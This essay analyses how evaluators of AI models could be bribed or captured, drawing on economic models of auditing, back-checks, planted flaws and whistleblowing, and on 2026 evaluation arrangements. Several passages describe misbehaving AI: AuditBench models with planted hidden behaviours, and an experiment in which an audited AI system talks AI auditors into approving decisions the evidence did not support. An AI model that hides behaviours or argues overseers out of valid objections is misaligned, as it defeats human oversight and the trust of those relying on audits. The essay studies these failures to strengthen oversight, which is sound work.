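| One person | A friendship or private favour | Deals with the team or organisation | Little, if colleagues stay |
| The whole team | A deal among its members, or shared loyalty to the developer | Promises of work or access for the organisation | Much of what is not written down |
| The organisation | A deal with its management | On-the-spot payments, and job offers to staff | Nearly all, unless there is a handover |

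Successors from a different organisation also have more reason to expose flaws that their predecessors hid. A researcher who reports that a colleague hid a flaw may damage their own employer, and their managers may prefer to fix the problem quietly. A rival organisation has no such reason to protect its predecessor, unless it expects the same protection from its own successor.

For embedded evaluators, replacing one person at a time every few years is probably the most practical routine, because the rest of the team can teach the newcomer. The overseer could then bring in another organisation less often, for a fresh assessment. Changing the organisation is much easier when evaluators only run short tests from outside, so the overseer can do it more often if it has enough qualified evaluators to choose from.

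## How would a false evaluation be discovered?

A successor could expose a false report, but so could others. An honest auditor might repeat the tests, the flaw that the report hid might cause an incident, outside researchers might find it, or someone who knew about the deal might talk. The overall probability of detection is *q*, and an evaluator's expected loss from lying is *q* times everything it stands to lose if caught. The examples so far have mostly assumed that *q* is 0.2.

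Suppose a back-check would expose a false report with probability 14%, a later incident with probability 6%, outside researchers with probability 15% and an insider with probability 5%. If these chances are independent, the overall probability of discovery, *q*, is about 35%. An evaluator with $10 million to lose and no moral objections would then hide the flaw for about $3.5 million. Even certain discovery would raise its price only to $10 million, so how early discovery comes also matters.

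### Sending an honest auditor at random

In Kofman and Lawarree's 1993 model of company audits, shareholders can use two kinds of auditor. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager, while external auditors are honest but expensive. The best contract may be to use internal auditors and send an external one at random. In AI evaluation, the internal auditor corresponds to an evaluator that depends on the developer, and the external auditor to a team the overseer employs to do back-checks.

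The overseer can make these checks less often if the penalty is larger. An evaluator that loses *L* when caught will refuse any bribe below *q* × *L*, so halving the number of checks requires doubling the penalty to deter the same bribes. In their 1996 model of two auditors, Kofman and Lawarrée noted that with no limit on penalties, the overseer could send the second auditor very rarely and still deter the first, provided each auditor expects the other to be honest.

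A check that finishes before the model's release has a further advantage, because it can take away what the developer was paying for. The developer then keeps its $100 million only if the check fails, so the design withstands bribery when

*q* × *L* ≥ (1 − *q*) × $100 million.

The table assumes that the honest team finds the hidden flaw 70% of the time and that each check costs $1 million.

| Share of evaluations checked | Chance of catching a false report | Loss needed if the check comes before release | Loss needed if it comes after release | Average cost per evaluation |
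|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | $1.33 billion | $1.43 billion | $0.1 million |
| 20% | 14% | $614 million | $714 million | $0.2 million |
| 50% | 35% | $186 million | $286 million | $0.5 million |
| 100% | 70% | $43 million | $143 million | $1 million |

Few evaluators have even the smallest of these amounts to lose. For an evaluator with only $10 million at risk, *q* would have to be about 91% before release. Two independent honest teams could barely reach that level if each checked every model, but an overseer with two such teams would hardly need the original evaluator. The checks cost little compared with the stake, but few people can do them.

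The scheme also depends on the second team being honest. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) considers a chain of guardians who have no ethical motives and monitor one another. Monitoring fails completely if rewards and penalties are capped and any two neighbours in the chain can bargain away a punishment. Adding a third or fourth layer of back-checks therefore doesn't help if a bribe can pass down the chain.

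An overseer may have to rely on such a chain because of confidentiality. Kofman and Lawarrée give the example of the US tax service, which cannot legally show tax returns to outside auditors and so must have its own staff check each other. Similarly, if a developer lets only a few approved evaluators see its internal records, only they can repeat an evaluation based on those records.

Finally, the overseer has to carry out the checks it has promised. Successful deterrence makes this harder, since back-checks that find nothing look like a waste of money. In *Incentives for corruptible auditors in the absence of commitment*, Khalil and Lawarree find that a principal who cannot commit to auditing may have no use for an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise, and that even very heavy penalties for fraud may not change this. An overseer of AI could commit itself by holding a public draw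 to select evaluations for back-checks. It might select one in five, which is the share of readings that engineers repeated in Gujarat.

### Incidents and replication

Incidents can expose a false evaluation without the overseer having to arrange anything, but they are a poor way to detect one. Somebody has to exploit the flaw, investigators have to trace the harm back to it, and the overseer has to reopen the old evaluation. If the chances of these steps are 30%, 50% and 40%, the false report has only a 6% chance of being exposed this way. Exposure may also come years later, when the researchers involved have moved on and the evaluator has spent its fee. For the worst flaws, it comes only after the disaster that the evaluation should have prevented.

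Once the model is public, outside researchers can often find a flaw sooner. A published evaluation helps them most when it specifies exactly which tests the evaluator ran and on which version of the model. Other people can try to reproduce a reported flaw, but they have nothing to reproduce if the report states only "we found no serious flaws", which is what a corrupt evaluator would naturally prefer to write. If the report instead lists 500 attempted attacks with their results, an outsider can repeat a sample of them and may catch a result that the evaluator changed.

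The developer also cannot bribe everyone who might read the report, which avoids Strulovici's problem. But outsiders usually cannot examine internal records or unreleased versions of the model, and some attacks are too dangerous to publish. In these cases, the overseer would have to keep the full test record and give it to a back-checker.

### Planting a flaw

Back-checks show whether an evaluator missed something that another team can find. An overseer can learn more by hiding something and checking whether the evaluator reports it.

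*But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) explains the idea with the example of a restaurant. Ann, the owner, hires Bob to compare the cash in the till with the night's bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, he will report one without counting, and if she pays him the same whatever he says, he has no reason to count. So Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob now has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

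Rahman's payments are easy to adapt. Suppose a proper evaluation costs the evaluator $1 million and always finds a planted flaw, and the overseer plants one in 10% of models. The overseer pays $10 million for reporting a planted flaw and about $1.11 million for a correct clean report. An evaluator that does the work receives $2 million on average, or $1 million after costs. An evaluator that skips the testing and always writes "clean" also makes $1 million on average, as does one that always writes "flawed". Slightly higher payments make honest work the best choice.

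If the evaluator finds only 70% of planted flaws, the payments must rise to at least $14.3 million and $1.59 million, because effort does less to improve the evaluator's accuracy. The overseer would also need to pay for verified flaws it did not plant, since real models have many of their own.

Similar tests are common in other fields. Rahman mentions American airport inspectors, whose screens sometimes show a fake image of a bomb, and police officers who come across wallets full of marked money. For an AI model, the overseer could plant a harmless flaw, such as a tendency to promote one fictional company, as long as it is about as hard to find as the flaws that matter.

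Rahman acknowledges that this contract is not collusion-proof. In his main example, a worker sometimes receives a secret instruction to shirk, and the monitor earns money by detecting it. If the worker tells the monitor about the instruction, the monitor can collect the payment without monitoring. Similarly, a developer that knows which copy of its model contains the planted flaw could tell the evaluator.

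A developer that knows which flaws were planted would never pay to hide one, so the evaluator could infer from any bribe that the flaw was real and safe to suppress. To test honesty as well as diligence, the overseer would have to hide which flaws were planted from the developer's staff who deal with the evaluator, or arrange fake bribe offers as well. This is difficult when the developer controls the model. Planted flaws are much easier to use as an open test of skill, on models that the overseer supplies.

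### How often do testers find planted flaws?

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 56 models built for this kind of test. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or secretly favouring a particular country, and direct questions usually do not reveal it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

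| What the investigator could do | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model and set its instructions | 35.5% |
| Also read results from a general-purpose automated audit | 30.9% |
| Also control the format of the model's input, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Also alter the model's internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

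Giving the investigator more access did not reliably improve detection. Control over the input format helped only when the investigator could try many prompts at once. Tools that read or changed the models' internal workings raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but made little difference on others. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes neglected a useful tool, could not separate signal from noise, or had the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion.

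Success also depended heavily on the behaviour and on how the researchers had introduced it. The best tool found 86.6% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models but barely improved on ordinary chat in the hardest. The automated audit did worse than chat overall, but with it the investigator spotted excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 with chat alone. An evaluator's score on planted flaws therefore indicates only how well it finds similar flaws, and a back-check that uses different methods from the original evaluation is more useful than an exact repeat.

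A skilled team today would probably exceed these success rates, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model with a limited budget. But the models it examined were much weaker than the ones that most concern an overseer. If a back-check found hidden flaws 35.5% of the time, checking one evaluation in five would give a *q* of about 7%.

### Was it a lie or a miss?

Low detection rates also make it harder to punish anyone fairly. When the overseer discovers that a model with a clean report had a serious flaw, the evaluator may have hidden the flaw or never found it. Suppose that 5% of evaluators that find a serious flaw take a bribe to hide it. The chance that a false clean report was a lie depends on how good evaluators are at finding flaws:

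| Flaws that evaluators find | False clean reports that are lies | False clean reports that are honest misses |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 49% | 51% |
| 70% | 10% | 90% |
| 58% | 6% | 94% |
| 35.5% | 3% | 97% |

At the lowest of these rates, if an overseer fined every evaluator that issued a false clean report, it would fine about 36 honest evaluators for each corrupt one. A bribed evaluator could also plausibly claim to have made an honest mistake.

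*Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy* (Che, Huang and Zhang, 2021) works out when a principal should listen to an error-prone supervisor. In the model, two people work on a joint project, and the supervisor reports whether each of them worked or shirked. With probability λ the supervisor sees the truth, and otherwise sees one of the four possible combinations at random. Because a hard worker can lose pay over a wrong report, the principal must offer higher pay to make working worthwhile.

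If the project would still succeed half the time with one person shirking, Che and colleagues' formulas imply that the principal should ignore even an honest supervisor, and pay everyone according to the project's result alone, unless λ is above 20%. If the supervisor might take bribes and the principal wants to prevent them, the threshold rises to 33%. At these thresholds, the supervisor correctly identifies what both people did 40% and 50% of the time, respectively, compared with 25% for guessing.

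Che and colleagues find that when supervision is neither very poor nor very good, the principal should tolerate some bribery, partly because a hard worker whom the supervisor has wrongly marked as a shirker can pay to have the mistake corrected. The result does not hold when there is only one worker, so it is a weak argument for letting developers bribe evaluators. The more useful lesson is that an overseer should not attach large penalties to a back-check until it knows how accurate the back-check is.

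An overseer can plant flaws to measure how often an evaluator misses them. If an evaluator finds 70% of planted flaws but misses four comparable real ones in a row at the same developer, the chance that all four were honest misses is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. For an evaluator that finds 35.5% of planted flaws, the chance is about 17%, so the same four misses are weak evidence of dishonesty. An overseer could respond to a single miss with retraining or another check, and reserve severe penalties for improbable patterns or direct evidence that the evaluator knew about the flaw. That evidence will usually come from test logs or from someone who was there.

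### Why investigate when nobody has complained?

Insiders are the most likely to know that a finding was dropped. They could be researchers at the evaluator, employees of the developer or, if the developer is pressing the evaluator to keep quiet, the evaluator's managers. Any of them may fear retaliation.

*Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) shows that an overseer that responds too faithfully to complaints can make it easier for a developer to silence insiders with threats. If the overseer investigates only after a complaint, the developer can infer from any investigation that somebody complained. The developer can therefore threaten insiders with severe retaliation if an investigation occurs. If the threat keeps them silent, there is no investigation and the developer never has to retaliate.

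The overseer can undermine this threat by sometimes investigating without a complaint. The developer then cannot tell whether its insider talked, so it must either give up the threat or retaliate, at a loss to itself, against someone who may have been loyal. In one of Chassang and Padró i Miquel's examples, the developer gains 5 units from misconduct and loses 10 from an investigation. To silence the insider, it must threaten a little over 4 units of harm, and it loses 20 units for each unit of harm it inflicts. The developer therefore loses more than 90 units in total if an investigation triggers the retaliation.

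If the overseer investigates 1% of the cases in which nobody complains, a developer that silences the insider loses only about 0.9 units on average, so it still gains from misconduct. If the overseer investigates about 5% of those cases, the average loss rises to 5 units, which cancels the whole gain.

The overseer should also ignore some complaints. Investigating half of them is enough here, because a 50% chance of losing 10 units cancels the 5 units gained from misconduct. The insider is protected because the overseer investigates cases with a complaint about 10 times as often as cases without one. If the overseer investigated every complaint, it would have to investigate about 10% of the other cases to give the insider the same protection, and most of that effort would fall on honest developers.

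*Corruption, Intimidation and Whistleblowing*, an earlier draft by Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2013), describes a British regulator whose experience fits this argument. The regulator, which reviews listed companies' accounts, used to investigate only after complaints, but around 2005 it also began to select companies itself. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year to 50. A company's own auditor is well placed to complain but risks losing the client, and the new policy gave auditors a way to deny having complained. But accounting standards were also changing across Europe at the time, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel call the case only suggestive.

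An overseer should therefore not take an absence of complaints as good news. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest first raising the rate of unprompted investigations until people start to complain, then raising the rates of unprompted and complaint-driven investigations in proportion. Insiders' protection stays the same during the second step, so a change in complaints reflects a change in conduct. If complaints fall from 12% of cases to 5%, at least 7% of cases must have involved misconduct beforehand. Protecting honest insiders also protects rivals and resentful employees who make false accusations, but this calculation works even if some complaints are malicious.

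Insiders also have to trust the overseer not to leak their names. The 2013 draft proposes reducing that risk by having each insider choose between two lotteries, with the overseer recording only the result. The lottery for insiders with no complaint might trigger an investigation 5% of the time, and the one for insiders with a complaint 50% of the time. Even someone who stole the records could not tell whether a particular insider had complained, but the overseer could estimate the share who had. If 14% of the results triggered an investigation, about 20% of insiders chose the complaint lottery.

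This protection suits confidential tips better than ordinary evaluation reports, which the developer normally reads. An evaluator could file a bland public report and privately warn the overseer, but only if the overseer sometimes orders further tests on models that nobody has warned it about. If it did this for 5% of 50 evaluations a year, it would order two or three such tests. Developers would complain about delays to models with clean reports, and the overseer could not reassure them by revealing which orders followed a warning.

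## How are evaluators captured without bribes?

An overseer can make bribery unprofitable and still receive reports that favour the developer. An evaluator may soften a finding without being asked, because it hopes to be invited back. It may also have come to share the developer's view of which risks matter, and report what it sincerely believes.

The bribery models describe neither case well. In those models, the developer and evaluator strike a bargain, the developer hides its payment from the overseer, and the evaluator knows its report is false. A captured evaluator may have made no bargain, and what it receives from the developer may be public, such as model access under a published agreement. An evaluator that believes its own report would also need much less payment, because it has no moral objection to overcome and doesn't expect to be exposed. For the same reason, the threat of losing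 income or paying a fine has little effect on it.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) argues that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few companies, which exposes it to capture by the industry and by ideology. Developers can influence evaluators through access to models, jobs, shares, donors, friendships and shared beliefs.

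### Access as a cheap side payment

Unlike a cash bribe, access can cost the developer far less than it is worth to the evaluator. Suppose a year's access to unreleased models costs a developer $50,000 in computing and staff time but is worth $5 million to the evaluator, whose research, donations and ability to hire all depend on it. The developer provides $100 of value for every dollar it spends. In Laffont and Tirole's model, λ, the extra cost of each dollar of value transferred, would be −0.99, whereas for a cash bribe it is zero or more.

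A developer can't buy unlimited influence at this rate, since an evaluator can use only so much access. But $5 million already exceeds the $2 million needed to buy an evaluator with $10 million in pay at risk and a detection probability of 0.2.

Evaluators also use the access developers give them for other work. METR uses this access, along with free computing tokens from developers, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Elizabeth Barnes, who leads METR, has written that several companies give it free access for research even when it is not evaluating their models. She listed this among the reasons METR is "not immune from conflicting incentives".

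An evaluator may hide an adverse finding to protect its future access, even if the developer never threatens it. Suppose that access is worth $20 million to the evaluator, and it guesses that its chance of losing access is 30% after an adverse report and 5% after a clean one. Reporting honestly then costs it an expected $5 million more in lost access than hiding the finding. If the expected penalty for hiding the finding is $2 million, the evaluator gains $3 million on average by staying silent. An overseer looking for a side payment would find only an ordinary access agreement.

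Withdrawing access can also save the developer money. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model of whistleblowing, retaliation hurts the developer as well as the insider, which limits how often the developer can carry out a threat. But a developer that stops inviting an evaluator saves $50,000, and other evaluators may realize they could lose access too. The main harm to the developer is to its reputation, and that harm is small if the evaluator cannot say publicly why the relationship ended.

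Little direct evidence shows how often access changes what evaluators report. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier work finding that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an essay critical of evaluators, says insiders have reported that they cannot publicly oppose AI companies without losing access. The insiders are anonymous, so their accounts are weak evidence.

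METR, by contrast, evidently kept its relationship with Anthropic after publishing a critical review of the company's risk report. Five months after the review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. But METR had accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion, so this case can't show what would happen after a finding that delayed a release.

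### Jobs and shares

A researcher can have a reason to be lenient before receiving any job offer. Take the researcher who earns $300,000 a year and would bury a finding for $120,000 if money were all that mattered. If developers paid $1.2 million a year for similar work and the researcher expected to stay for four years, the job would be worth an extra $3.6 million. An adverse report that lowered the chance of getting it by only five percentage points would cost the researcher $180,000 on average, which is more than the bribe.

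Evaluators have difficulty competing with AI companies' pay. Barnes has written that because this pay is soaring, METR's recruiting depends partly on how much money it can raise. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) points out that one evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR's disclosure checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment, because the question covered only current jobs.

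Evaluators who hope to work for a developer don't always have a reason to be lenient, since the developer's safety team might prefer to hire the person who found the worst flaw in its model. The pressure to be lenient is probably strongest when a finding would stop a launch, because that would upset managers well beyond the safety team.

Owning shares creates a more direct conflict. If a former employee of the developer still holds $5 million of its stock, an honest but adverse report that cuts the share price by 2% would cost that person $100,000. Selling the shares removes this incentive, though not any loyalty to former colleagues. Investments can also bias an evaluator against a developer. Bak-Coleman notes that Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which later became an outside assessor of Anthropic's rival OpenAI. The public announcements do not disclose whether Anthropic still holds that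 stake or has any control over Goodfire.

### Who funds the evaluators?

Evaluators that turn down developers' fees need other funding. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's abilities and risks. Developers carried out 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. There were few outside evaluators, and the same ones appeared in several developers' cards. Some received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate. Most of the funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

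Concentration above chance is unsurprising, because donors choose deliberately what to support. But it does mean that a few donors' decisions can affect many evaluators at once. If donors support evaluators whose views they find sensible, the evaluators that survive will tend to share those views, even if the donors never give instructions or change anyone's mind.

The study could trace only ties that evaluators and funders had disclosed. Because developers write the system cards, it also missed any evaluation that a developer chose not to cite. A count of evaluations also does not measure how much each one mattered to a release decision.

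Even careful disclosure depends on definitions. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves. These figures include only donors who worked for a developer when they gave, so they would exclude a gift from someone who had just left with valuable shares. The percentages also can't show what an evaluator hopes to receive next year or which studies it decided not to propose.

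It is also unclear whether such donations bias evaluators for or against the donors' employers. Employees may support evaluators because their employers' products worry them, but their wealth still depends partly on how well those employers do.

Donors and publicity may even favour alarming results. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators gain attention by showing that a model can do something new and frightening, and that developers benefit too, because a dangerous ability is also evidence of a powerful product. In the bribery models, the developer always wants to suppress an adverse finding. Under these incentives, it might welcome a report that its model is a skilled hacker but still want to hide a flaw that would delay the release, so a frightening report does not prove that the evaluator is independent. Leicht adds that many evaluators share funders with the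 policy groups that lobby for more evaluations, which makes both look self-interested.

### What if developers pay to be scored?

Evaluators could also charge the companies they assess. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, an evaluator that publishes test scores, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers. In each of 40 monthly rounds, the developers divided their budgets among research, safety and product work. Customers chose models partly by test score, but their satisfaction depended on the models' true abilities.

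In the version with a captured evaluator, the evaluator became a company that earned fees from developers. Developers could pay for extra attempts at a test and keep the best score. Those that paid also learned early what would score well on new tests. The evaluator never had to falsify a measurement. The best of ten equally noisy attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the developer's true score. Dave and colleagues cite a real case in which Meta privately tested 27 variants of a model on a public leaderboard before releasing Llama 4.

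Dave and colleagues ran the simulation in two modes, one in which all the participants followed fixed rules and one in which language models made the strategic decisions for developers, funders and the regulator. They ran only two matched pairs of the language-model version. Capture widened the gap between published scores and customers' satisfaction by 0.011 in one pair and 0.008 in the other. These are small changes on a scale where most developers' abilities started between 0.25 and 0.55.

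The effect of capture on competition differed between the two modes. In 30 runs with fixed rules, capture raised an index of market concentration by 0.041, though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. With language models, the index fell by 0.029. One developer gained about eight percentage points of market share in those runs while spending less of its budget on safety.

Dave and colleagues call the reversal suggestive and say that two runs can indicate the effect's direction but not its size. They also chose settings that made the effect easy to see, including no delay before scores appeared. The simulation therefore supports requiring developers to disclose every attempt, but it can't show how much harm paid scoring does. It also leaves out the evaluator's judgement, which friendships and shared beliefs are most likely to affect.

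### Shared beliefs and social ties

Regulators can come to see things as an industry does, often because they admire its people or belong to the same social circle. People who study regulation call this *cultural capture*. An evaluator might absorb a developer's assumptions about which dangers are realistic, how much testing is enough, or how much delay is reasonable.

Such assumptions can change a verdict without anyone ignoring evidence. Suppose a test result is six times as likely from a model with a serious flaw as from one without. An evaluator who trusts the developer puts the chance of such a flaw at 5% before seeing the result and 24% after. A more sceptical evaluator goes from 20% to 60%. If both report a flaw whenever they think it more likely than not, only the sceptic will report it. Both have reasoned correctly, and the first may be right to trust the developer. But the overseer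 can't tell from the two reports whether the first evaluator's trust came from knowledge of the developer or from friendship.

Social ties between evaluators and developers are common. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also worked in a shared research centre that hosted some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

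Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's systems is married to an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that the appointment came after the investigation ended. This reply answers the charge that the investigator was judging a spouse's organisation, but not the broader point that investigators and developers belong to the same small community.

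### How AI auditors gave way

A good explanation may sway an auditor even if it has no friends, career or donors. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a 2026 experiment in which one AI system audited another's decisions. The 150 invented cases covered purchasing, exceptions to access rules, and the disclosure of models' weaknesses. In every case, the audited system had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the relevant policy.

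In one case, a model passed its overall test but performed badly on support requests from small businesses. The policy required the developer to disclose such a weakness or have an approved fix, and the auditor noticed that the evidence did not show whether the developer had done either. The audited system admitted this, but argued that it would be reasonable to approve the model with a disclosure and do more testing later.

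After replies like this, auditors switched from objecting to approving, sometimes with caveats, in 12% of cases, although they had received no new evidence. Reminding them to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish as evidence reduced the rate to 4%. When the audited system could not reply, the auditors wrongly approved none of 25 cases.

The comparison is small. If the true rate of wrongful approval were 12% even without a reply, a sample of 25 cases would still contain no wrongful approvals about 4% of the time. The experiment also included no cases in which the audited system deserved approval, so it can't show whether the reminder would make auditors reject good explanations too. AI auditors may also respond to persuasion differently from people.

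Still, the auditors in the experiment often noticed the gap at once but did not act on it, so better detection would not have prevented the failure. With the reminder, failures remained only in cases about disclosing weaknesses, especially where the audited system could read the auditor's full reasoning and aim its reply at the exact point in doubt. Human evaluators also discuss draft findings with developers, often for good reason, since developers can correct real mistakes.

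### Do evaluations serve the companies?

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that ties like these undermine the whole AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations that includes METR and Transluce. In Bak-Coleman's account, billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has spent heavily on AI safety.

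Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the details would trust the assessment materially less. People would probably distrust an environmental inspector funded by a charity with similar ties to oil companies. The argument concerns public trust as much as actual bias, so it does not require proof that a donor changed a finding, and it cannot show that METR's or Transluce's findings are wrong.

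The essay on the "flagship project" goes further and argues that evaluations help AI companies. It argues that evaluators test models for free and give the companies good publicity, while the companies can ignore the results. In its view, evaluations also shift the burden of proof onto outsiders, who have to show that a model is dangerous when the company should have to show that it is safe. The author advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, and urges donors to fund that group instead of evaluators, so the author also has an interest in where the money goes.

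Leicht argues that each time a company releases a model despite an alarming evaluation and no disaster follows, the next warning becomes easier to dismiss. The Belfer Center found that companies seldom publicly documented a proportionate response, which makes Leicht's argument more plausible.

Defenders of evaluators have several replies, the first of which concerns money. METR says it takes no funding from frontier AI companies, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* credits philanthropy with helping to fill a gap left by the lack of a suitable funding mechanism. A donor who owns shares in a developer usually has less influence than the developer would have as a paying client. But the separation is incomplete, since according to Barnes, METR is open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they are not senior decision-makers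 and such gifts make up less than half of its funding.

Defenders also point out that expertise is scarce. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to evaluating models. A commenter on the flagship essay compared this to financial regulators recruiting from Wall Street because they need people who understand it, and thought critics should identify bad decisions instead of suspicious associations. That is a fair demand to make of anyone alleging bias, but it is harder to meet when the alleged bias consists of questions an evaluator never asked.

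The best reply is that evaluators with access can find things outsiders could not. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows evaluators material that the public cannot see. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR also needed to see more than a summary to discover that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

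Another commenter disputed the claim that evaluations distract from regulation, arguing that laws are easier to pass when evaluators already exist, because lawmakers need only make a voluntary practice compulsory. Kalkar and colleagues describe a July 2026 Illinois law that will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law weakens the essay's claim that evaluations depend on regulations that do not exist, though requiring an audit does not by itself oblige developers to act on its findings.

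The critics have shown that evaluators are exposed to developers' influence, but not how much it has changed their conclusions. METR's critical findings make complete capture unlikely. A milder bias in developers' favor can't be ruled out, because nobody has a comparable set of reports by evaluators without these ties.

### Which designs still work?

Secret random rewards do little to prevent capture without bribes, because it involves no deal for either side to refuse. Heavier fines can deter an evaluator from knowingly softening a report, but an evaluator that believes its softened report is accurate will not think the fines apply to it.

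Guaranteed access works much better because it removes the $5 million expected cost of honesty in the earlier example. Brundage and colleagues set the same goal, that an evaluator's access and finances should be secure whatever it finds. If the overseer cannot guarantee access, a reward of just over $3 million for reporting the flaw would make reporting more profitable than silence. This is far less than the $100 million needed to match the developer's whole stake, but it would protect only against the fear of losing access, not against a bribe.

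Rewards for verified findings can even help with sincere bias. The trusting evaluator who saw a 24% chance of a serious flaw would not have reported one. If a finding earned $1 million once the overseer confirmed it, submitting the evidence would be worth $240,000 on average, so the evaluator would probably submit it and let the overseer decide. This works only for flaws that someone else can check.

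| Design | What it can counter | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access and central payment | Fear of losing access or fees | Job hopes, donors and shared beliefs |
| Rewards for verified findings | Reluctance to report a flaw that others can check | Bias in judgements of overall risk |
| Fines for false reports | Deliberate softening | Sincere bias |
| Secret random rewards | Very little, without a deal to disrupt | All four channels |
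| Several evaluators | Ties that affect only one of them | Donors and beliefs they share |
| Rotation | Friendships with the developer's staff | A shared culture, and the need for a next job |
| Back-checks | Bias from any source, if the checkers do not share it | Questions that neither team asks |

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators so that they don't become too familiar with the developer. Rotating or adding evaluators will help less if they all come from the same social circle. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked developers to bring in several organisations with different viewpoints and let them publish their disagreements. That is more useful than adding another evaluator with the same donors and training as the existing ones.

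Kalkar and colleagues would also have lawmakers set the criteria for which risks warrant government intervention, while evaluators would only apply them. This limits the effect of evaluators' shared beliefs, but gives developers more reason to lobby the lawmakers.

An overseer could test for bias by giving the same test records to evaluators who have worked closely with the developer and to evaluators who have not. If the first group consistently reached milder verdicts, the relationship would be affecting their judgment, though they might be milder because they know more, not because they are biased. Checking the verdicts against later evidence could help show which group was right.

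The AI-auditor experiment suggests a simpler safeguard. Evaluators would file a dated first verdict with the overseer before hearing the developer's explanation. They could change it afterwards only if they cited new evidence or stated which of their original requirements they had dropped and why. *Who Audits the Auditors?* proposes a similar rule but warns that it may be too strict, because a good argument can legitimately change how an auditor reads the same facts. Requiring a written reason would still allow such changes, and the overseer could see how often developers' explanations changed evaluators' minds.

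## How well do the AI evaluation arrangements of 2026 resist collusion?

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices, and six AI companies signed a White House accord that includes independent assessments. Evaluators now see more than they did a year earlier and have stronger rights to publish. But developers still choose their evaluators and decide whether to invite them back, so an evaluator that speaks freely about one model can still lose access to the next.

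### OpenAI's terms in 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the terms on which outsiders tested its models in 2024. Testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviewed and approved whatever they published, to protect confidential information and check accuracy. In the contract excerpts it released, both the tester's work and the terms of the contract counted as OpenAI's confidential information. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish results from an unreleased model.

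A developer with this power can keep a finding from the public without bribing anyone. In the $100 million example, it could refuse approval and pay nothing, however large a bribe the evaluator would require. One excerpt allowed researchers to publish results from versions that OpenAI had already released, but by then users would have the flawed model.

OpenAI offered to pay all its testers, in money or free use of its models, and some declined. It said payment never depended on the results.

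### METR inside Anthropic

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-person METR team access like that of its own employees. The team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but it can make METR remove certain sensitive information (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

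Anthropic compared the team to the examiners who work inside large American banks. The comparison overstates the team's independence, because bank examiners work for the government and banks cannot choose them.

Anthropic's test of independence is that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition fairly well. It took no payment for its autumn assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It also had other funding, with commitments of around $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026. Operational dependence is harder to avoid, because an embedded team cannot work without the company's computers, records and permission.

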